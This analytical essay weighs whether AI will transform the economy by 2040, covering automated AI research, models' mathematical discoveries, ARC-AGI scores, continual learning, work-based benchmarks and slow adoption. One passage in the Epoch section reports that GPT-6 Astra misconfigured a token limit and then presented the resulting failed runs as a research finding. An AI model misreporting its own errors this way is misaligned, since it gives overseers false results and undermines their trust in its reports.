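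Davidson adds that anyone who doubts the first link has to explain the faster progress some other way. Unless hiring or the growth of experiment compute also sped up, the same research effort must be producing more than before, which makes the third link look stronger. Adopting reinforcement learning late could have had this effect, but only temporarily, because a company can adopt a known method only once.

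Poor measures of productivity also weaken the evidence for the first link. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Patel cites OpenAI's finding that the heaviest 10% of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer, but this measures spending, not results. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. These problems are a good reason not to give much weight to the close match between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one.

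Compute for experiments is the weak point of the second link. A hundred times as many researchers can't make progress if they are all waiting for the same chips. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. The doubling is still consistent with a milder view, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The years after compute growth slows matter more for 2040, and no company has yet had to do research with a nearly fixed supply of chips.

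The third link depends on how fast good ideas run out. Davidson measures this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, and once AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the last. Counting gains that came from larger training runs as algorithmic progress makes r look too high, so the doubts about scale-dependent methods apply here as well. Even if r is below 1, automating the research would still make progress much faster than it is today, and with more than a decade left before 2040, that could be enough for reading 4.

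The choice of benchmarks affects this link too. METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica doubts that it extends to more complex work. The models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which supports that doubt because designing them is research that calls for judgement. But the loop may not need such judgement if Patel is right that AI research consists mostly of problems with measurable answers. It could then run for years and produce models that are extraordinary at those problems but less good at other paid work.

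## Whether language models can produce new ideas

AI systems that do research on their successors will need some ideas that nobody has had. A few years ago, Patel asked Amodei why models that knew so many fields had not combined their knowledge to make a discovery. Patel later said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much medicine should be able to notice that two known facts about a drug pointed to something new.

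Sceptics have offered several explanations for the lack of discoveries, often more than one at once. These are separate claims, and the evidence since 2025 counts against some of them much more than others.

### Recombination, insight and generalisation

The recombination objection is that language models can only rearrange the text they were trained on. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described them as systems with a gigantic memory and good retrieval that can't invent solutions to new problems. The best argument for this is that pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote. A new idea is unlike anything people wrote, so a well-trained model should give it low probability.

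Patel's Skeptic also complains that language models lack insight. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently. But training a model on one copy of Copernicus, with no other astronomy in its data, can't be expected to affect everything relevant that it writes afterwards. Each training example changes the parameters only slightly, so the idea has to appear many times in many contexts. Sutton went further when Patel interviewed him in September 2025. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, so nothing in the model changes when events turn out differently from what it predicted.

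The generalisation objection is that language models do poorly on problems unlike their training data. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a model with enough stored patterns can be very skilled without being intelligent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

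A model could succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. For example, it might find a new theorem by combining old ones but still need thousands of examples to learn a theorem someone else found.

### Compression and grokking

Patel's Believer answers the recombination objection with an argument about compression, which means storing the same information in less space. A compression program gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. If a model gives the next token a probability of 50%, the program can store it in 1 bit. If the probability is 10%, the program needs about 3.3 bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file.

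Memorising compresses data poorly, for the same reason as in Gwern's example of sums. A table of Mars's nightly positions gets longer every year, while the laws of planetary motion stay the same length and reproduce the whole table. Believer concludes that training favours learning laws over memorising tables, and that the best way to compress a physics textbook, and so to predict how an unfinished argument in it continues, would be to understand the physics. As evidence, Believer notes that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language.

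Patel's Skeptic replies that holding a compressed explanation is different from being able to find one. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing it afterwards did not make him more intelligent. Plato was no less intelligent for not knowing modern biology. With a language model, the training process found the compressed explanation, and the finished model only holds it. I think this is a good reply, since the compression argument can show that a model understands known physics but not whether it could discover new physics.

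The history of astronomy suggests that learning only to predict could also hinder new ideas. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Terence Tao*, the UCLA mathematician points out that Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's but much less accurate, because astronomers had spent more than a thousand years adjusting Ptolemy's. The sun-centred theory became the more accurate one only with Kepler's work. A learning system that chose theories only by how well they predicted the planets' positions would have kept Ptolemy's, though one that also favoured shorter theories might have switched.

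Believer answers the question of insight by pointing to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the rule behind them. Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results. The networks soon got every training entry right but did no better than chance on the missing ones. In some runs, after hundreds of times more training, they got nearly all the missing entries right too. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed one such network and found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle, much as people add hours on a clock.

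Believer expects larger models, trained on more varied data, to learn this way more often and eventually to learn from single insights. Skeptic objects that grokking is orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. That seems right, since a child does not need to hear about the sun hundreds of times. But grokking is still good evidence that training can replace a table with a rule, so it supports the compression argument.

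However, the Copernicus example doesn't account for what models can do with information in the prompt. Skeptic also mentions that models could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent 33% of the time. When such a fact is in the prompt, models reverse it easily. A current model that reads a new theory in its prompt can likewise apply it for the rest of the session. The model loses the theory after the session unless someone stores it. This seriously limits learning on the job, but it does not stop a model from having or using a new idea.

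### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test generalisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge from the internet should not help.

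In a 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet doubted that approaches driven by scaling would solve the puzzles, and said that existing methods had plateaued. He was right about pretraining. GPT-4o scored about 5%, and GPT-4.5, with far more pretraining, scored only about 10%. But a little over six months after the interview, o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%. These results support the objection under reading 1 but count against it under reading 2.

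ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, many of which interact. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve all of the games.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
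| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2); 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified the 100% score. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the software around the model. If that software only helps the model keep notes over a long game, the model still did the reasoning, but if its designers built in knowledge of how such games work, they did some of the generalising themselves. ARC Prize describes the set-up as adapted to OpenAI's models, which suggests that the designers didn't build in such knowledge.

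These scores show that language models can solve puzzles they have never seen. They are weaker evidence that models can solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles, because developers can train models on the published examples and generate thousands more. OpenAI had included most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles in o3's training. Models that had done well on one version of the test also started close to zero on the next, while people coped with both, which fits Sutskever's complaint.

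But models have been taking less time to do well on each new version of the test. They needed about five years on ARC-AGI-1, at most a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2 and eight months on ARC-AGI-3. By Chollet's own definition, the most informative score is the one from the day a new kind of test is released, before developers can prepare for it. The latest such score available is from March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%.

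### Theorems that nobody had proved

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of the recombination objection than puzzles, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science.

One of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, where each of *n* variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for any method, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). By Anthropic's account, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human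 input.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that models repeat the most likely text. Many published results assumed the hypothesis, so a model that repeated the literature would have treated it as true.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximation. Proofs in this area depend on codes, which rewrite a proposed solution as a long string so that a few spot checks will expose a false solution. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike existing codes. She also complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Her description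 is the best single piece of evidence against the objection that language models only recombine existing ideas, since she knew the existing codes well and had strong reason to notice a borrowed one.

By late November, such results no longer came from just one company or one lucky run. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture on the same day. Valiant's conjecture is that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a matrix. For an *n*-by-*n* matrix, Anthropic showed that the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where *c* is some positive constant, and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power of *n* equals exp(k log n) for some constant *k*, so both bounds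 eventually exceed every power of *n*, as the conjecture requires.

### How OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. The official statement of the problem allows four answers. Versions A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth. Versions C and D require an example of breakdown, in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

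Infinite speed does not require infinite energy. If a whirling region shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles, its volume falls eightfold and its energy per unit of volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves. The difficulty comes from viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Each such step increases both the fluid's acceleration and the viscous force eightfold, so the viscous force never becomes negligible.

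If an outside force is allowed, one can pick any flow that reaches infinite speed, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over the outside force. Normally that force would become infinite too, but OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a flow in which it stays smooth. In this flow, a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that what remains is smooth. This construction was the new part of the proof.

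People had already found the general approach. According to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a strategy radically different from what most mathematicians were trying. OpenAI's system relied heavily on this strategy. So did a rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were using several AI models to solve related problems.

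OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They assigned separate groups of AI agents to all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and to other famous problems. About 100 agents then took roughly 50 hours to solve an easier problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used another AI system to pass the most useful findings between groups. The winning group had around 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes produced 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, about as many as OpenAI's models reportedly wrote for all users in a day in 2024.

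The dispute over credit is about how much OpenAI borrowed. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI started working on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI says it acted on a rumour, that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Even by OpenAI's account, people chose the problem and had already published the approach, and the agents found the flow that made the approach work.

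### The Riemann hypothesis

In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, from 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and therefore how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

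The Riemann hypothesis result also weakens the suspicion that earlier results came from AI solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. That suspicion was reasonable, since OpenAI had tried its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and announced the one they solved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign to watch for.

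Alpöge's statement describes how he and Claude divided the work. The proof is based on an argument by Stepanov, who had dealt with an easier version of the hypothesis, but one of Stepanov's tools has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right comparable case. They then tried to replace the missing tool with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge writes that from about that point it far outpaced him. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI's AI had produced in early October, so the proof builds partly on mathematics that another company's system had found six weeks earlier.

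Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. That may be true of this proof, but it isn't true of such results in general. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's comparison between the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude and OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results, most of which came from a single prompt.

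The proof seems to meet Tao's condition by making new connections. Torres reports that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years and that, on Tao's first look, it also seems to draw on much of the Langlands programme, a large project to link number theory with other fields. Nobody understands the proof yet, so it is hard to tell whether it also contains a new type of mathematics. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) says a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that something nobody can understand isn't a proof. Their objection is about what mathematicians want from a proof, so it isn't evidence that the ideas are old.

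The objection that all this is recombination would also apply to most of what human mathematicians do. Aaronson (2026) made fun of that objection in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Patel compared Kepler to a language model that tries random ideas, because Kepler spent years testing musical harmonies and regular solids against the planets before he found his laws. Kepler used precise observations to decide which ideas to drop, and a model can now use Lean to do the same.

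These results are relevant to readings 2 and 3. OpenAI used an unreleased model, thousands of agents and a huge amount of inference compute, and no model with pretraining alone has produced a comparable proof.

### Posing questions and founding fields

A narrower objection still stands. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one kind of mathematical work, and that machines took over other kinds long ago, including the calculation that once took up about half of eminent mathematicians' working lives. Ord ranks asking the right questions and opening new fields above proof, and finds very little evidence that AI can do either.

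A machine that proves theorems quickly would still need good questions, because there are too many statements to try. There are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would almost never reach an interesting one. Ord also calculates that if stating a theorem takes 100 bits of information, the question of whether it is true already contains 99 of them, and the answer adds the last one.

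New fields can be simple as well as deep. Ord thinks someone could have explained the geometry of curved and higher-dimensional spaces to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of it for another two thousand years.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast how a good question can matter without producing a result. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. Lagrange noticed that the known methods depended on symmetry. Rearranging the four letters in *ab* + *cd* gives only three different values, which makes it possible to reduce a fourth-degree equation to an easier third-degree one. He asked whether something similar was possible with five letters but did not find the answer. About fifty years later, Abel proved that no general formula exists. Galois reached the same conclusion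 in a way that led to group theory, which physicists and cryptographers now use.

It is hard to train a model to judge how fruitful an idea will be, because an automatic checker would give Abel's proof and Galois's the same mark. Mathematicians of the time also misjudged Galois's work and rejected the papers he submitted. Tao similarly argues that, across science, AI has made ideas so easy to produce that the scarce skill is now judging them, but whether an idea proves fruitful depends on what later generations do with it. He doubts that reinforcement learning can teach this judgement in the way it teaches models to solve well-defined problems.

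In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is impatient with people who respond to each AI achievement by naming a harder one. Patel admitted to Sanderson that he was doing this himself. The criticism doesn't apply to Ord, who published his essay on 23 August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. He already accepted that AI was automating proof, and he allowed that it might master the higher activities very soon. The new code in the Unique Games proof is a small step in that direction, because Ord counts finding new mathematical objects among the important kinds of work beyond proof.

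Patel replies to Ord that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so this ability may be less necessary than it sounds. Together with his point that AI research consists mostly of problems with measurable answers, this argument is persuasive for the next few years of work on language models. It is less persuasive for the development of a whole technology. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI can count as transformative by doing everything that human scientists do in developing such a technology, including deciding what to look for. The other ways of meeting the definition don't require that ability, since few jobs involve founding a field.

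Sanderson's own test is informal. He has interviewed mathematicians since 2025 and listens for a change in how they talk about AI. He would be impressed if they started saying that a conversation with a model had helped them decide what to study.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a more definite test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date is well chosen because Einstein had by then published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, so the model could check its answer against this.

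Historians have a use for such models too, and researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of them called Ranke-4B. The earliest has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of text written before 1913. The researchers were trying to recover how people of the period thought and did not expect the model to discover new physics. Training it took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 500,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody seems to have tried Hassabis's test on a model large enough for failure to be much evidence that language models can't produce new ideas.

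There may be too little text from 1911 or earlier to train a large enough model in the usual way. Ten times as much text as Ranke-4B had would still be less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Developers could add synthetic text and reinforcement learning, but the 1911 model would have to generate the synthetic text itself, because text from a modern model would reveal the answer. Later knowledge could also get into the training data through a modern preface or a misdated book. A success without such leaks would be strong evidence that a model can build a theory, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because it might only reflect the shortage of text.

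The test would not fully answer Ord's objection if the researchers told the model what to look for. Einstein had spent years arriving at the question of how to fit gravity into relativity, and a prompt could give the model that question in one sentence. In a harder version, the researchers would give the model the physics journals of 1911 and ask it what was worth working on.

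## Why capable models may still not transform the economy

In November 2026, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He had once expected such abilities to arrive together. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled asking Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson had correctly answered that it would be one more benchmark.

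Video editing is less clearly specified than a Millennium problem, which comes with a complete written statement and a proof that either works or doesn't. An editor gets hours of footage and a vague request, and has to find out what the client considers a good cut, which clients often can't explain until they see a bad one.

### What an employee learns in six months

In a July 2025 interview with the technology talk show TBPN, Patel argued that a lack of continual learning was holding back AGI more than any lack of intelligence. A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so a correction helps only until the session is over. A new human editor may not be much help in the first weeks, but after six months she knows which digressions the client keeps and which mistakes annoy him, mostly from small corrections that nobody wrote down.

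One substitute is to keep everything in the prompt. If an employee takes in 2,000 words an hour, as Patel assumes, 1,000 hours of work come to about 2.7 million tokens. That is not far above the 2-million-token limit he mentioned in 2025. But an agent must also remember its own work, and at 50 tokens a second it would write 180 million tokens in those 1,000 hours. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion, Patel's example, takes 250,000 times as many comparisons. Newer designs reduce the computation needed by skipping most of these comparisons, but they may also miss important information.

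Many agents instead write notes and read them at the start of the next session. Notes work well for facts, such as where the client keeps the footage, but badly for skills. Patel has compared the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

A company could change the model's parameters by retraining it on six months of its own work and the client's corrections, but one client probably produces far too few examples for a model that learns this inefficiently. Training on new material can also erase old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because the same parameters hold both. To reduce this, developers can mix in old examples or train a small set of extra parameters for each customer. The second method protects the original model but limits how much it can learn.

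Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. The published evidence for that method is narrower. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image tasks and found that ordinary networks gradually became worse at learning new ones, with accuracy falling from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. Continual backprop prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few little-used units. This showed how a network can keep learning new tasks, but catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, the loss of old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with language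 models.

Research in 2026 does not seem to have solved the problem. In November, Patel still said that models were less productive because they lacked learning abilities. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, guessed in October 2025 that closing this and other gaps would take a decade, according to StationLM's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). That would still be before 2040. Better notes, longer contexts and frequent retraining would fall under reading 3, but Oak Lab's approach would not.

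A solution could have sudden effects, because copies of a model working as accountants, programmers and researchers could pool what they learned, whereas one person's experience stays with that person. Patel told TBPN that such a model would effectively be superintelligent.

### Tests made from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on something close to freelance work. It contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each on average. An agent has to deliver the whole project. Human judges then compare its work with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share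 of projects on which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good.

The best agent had a success rate of 2.5% in October 2025. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents handed in corrupt or empty files and ignored parts of the instructions. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, according to The Decoder. The odds of success had risen about 7.5-fold in nine months, and another such rise would take the rate to 59% by April 2027. But two dates are weak evidence of a trend, and Claude Fable 5 alone accounted for more than half of the percentage-point increase.

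OpenAI's GDPval had already given a much more favorable result. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks from their own work, and other professionals then chose between a model's answer and a person's without knowing which was which. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) cites headlines that GPT-5.2 had matched experts, but reports that models failed when Epoch's Anson Ho gave them three of his own tasks, each 30 to 60 minutes long.

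*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

In October 2026, Epoch tried to test models on more of the job. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire, and got one attempt with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff.

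Meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't save 65% of the labour. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager who didn't recheck the set-up would have published a false result. On the other hand, Epoch had removed a chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. Including that task would have raised the scores. Hong repeated the comparison in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which also fell short of the employee standard.

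| Test | What the model must do | Best result in these sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch's own tasks | Work like a new hire, with one attempt | 65% of criteria (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver a whole freelance project | 16.1% of projects (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase | Piece together information from many documents | 3% of tasks fully solved (Fable 5) |

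OpenAI published the first figure and The Decoder reported the last. The rows can't be compared as grades, because a model can meet most of the criteria on every task and fully solve almost none. On AA-Briefcase, stronger models' failures were also harder to notice than weaker models' failures, because the stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several sources. Someone has to redo much of the work to find such errors.

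Reports from software engineering are more positive. The newsletter Latent Space used over 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and called it a fully capable AI engineer. This is consistent with the other results, because programs come with tests and written specifications that most work lacks. Patel puts information technology at about 1% of the economy and says well-scoped programming is only a small part of that.

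### What employers have gained so far

Controlled studies of productivity go out of date quickly as models improve. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considered this estimate unreliable because some programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Both trials predate the models of late 2026, so their main lesson is that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

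Company accounts show little effect from AI so far. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Competition could explain this, since rivals that all save money may pass the savings on to customers. But inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also flat, which is harder to reconcile with a large gain in output.

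Individuals have taken up AI much faster than these accounts suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than for the personal computer or the internet. But it estimates the benefit to US consumers at $172 billion a year, equivalent to only a little over half a percent of US output. Job losses attributed to AI have also been small so far. US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, while American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

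### Physical work

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs.

Robots can't learn physical work the way models learned to write, because the web has no record of the forces people's fingers apply when they fold a shirt. Developers have to collect such data by steering robots remotely, or train robots in simulations that get friction and soft materials slightly wrong. Mistakes in physical work also do more damage than mistakes in writing. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public only in 2020. Karpathy, drawing on his years at Tesla, similarly warned that a demonstration is far from a product.

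Automating physical work would also require building enough robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 new industrial robots in 2024, roughly the same as in each of the three years before. If production grew 50% every year from then on, manufacturers would have built about a billion robots by 2040, compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. Most of today's industrial robots are also single-purpose arms that couldn't do jobs such as cleaning a hotel room.

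Whether automating cognitive work would be enough depends on the definition of transformative AI, and under Karnofsky's threshold of half of wages, the result is close. The economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of US wages. Replacing all of them would fall just short of the threshold, and further short worldwide, since poorer countries have fewer such jobs. However, Karnofsky counts tasks rather than whole jobs, so automating the paperwork in a nurse's job, for example, would help make up the difference.

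The rough definition of transformative AI concerns its effects, which the need for physical work could limit. Suppose an economy spends half its labour on cognitive tasks and half on physical ones, and needs both in fixed proportion. If AI does all the cognitive work and everyone else moves to physical work, output doubles and then stops growing. Industrialisation raised British income per person more than tenfold over two centuries. A single doubling is much smaller, though if it took ten years, growth would be 7% a year, far faster than at any point in the Industrial Revolution. The limit also disappears if the AI can design good robots and the factories that make them. Cognitive automation would then eventually be enough, but building the robots and factories could delay the transformation past 2040.

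### The argument from slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast society does. When Narayanan and Kapoor earlier called AI a "normal" technology, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they applied the same word to electricity and the internet. They therefore disagree with the believers more about speed and control than about the eventual size of AI's effects.

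Electricity is a useful precedent. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but many at first only replaced the steam engine that drove all their machines with one big electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. A similar forty-year delay after ChatGPT would end in the 2060s.

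Drug development shows how one slow step limits the whole process. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. AI that discovered drugs instantly would make the process only 1.5 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could shorten the testing. They criticise people who end their analysis at the bottleneck, as well as people who expect superintelligence to remove it.

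Laws can also adapt faster than factories did. Delaware, where many US companies register, has drafted a 30-month trial in which AI agents would run companies that can own assets (Linford, 2026, *Delaware reimagines the company for an age of AI agents*). A draft law is far from enough to change the economy, but companies designed around AI would have no old routines to reorganise. An established firm that needs twenty years to change may lose its customers to such a company in five.

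Cost slows adoption too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. They expect AI's impact to become even more uneven across the economy. Falling prices would make AI worth using for more of today's tasks, but the newest models will probably remain too expensive for much ordinary work.

### The reply from automated research

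Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he expects the obstacles to disappear quickly. He thinks models that are good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, because the field has measurable targets, such as how fast a system masters a new video game. He expects these advances to be useful for many other tasks, as past ones were. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and both proved useful far more widely. On this view, which depends on reading 4, nobody has to teach a model video editing, because a later system will learn it as a person does.

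Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining a good metric is most of the work. Building a score for "good employee" that a model can't game may be as hard as building the employee. Kapoor and colleagues report a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and in their own tests expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also concludes from early evidence that it can't. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed shows that AI can help research a great deal without being able to take it over.

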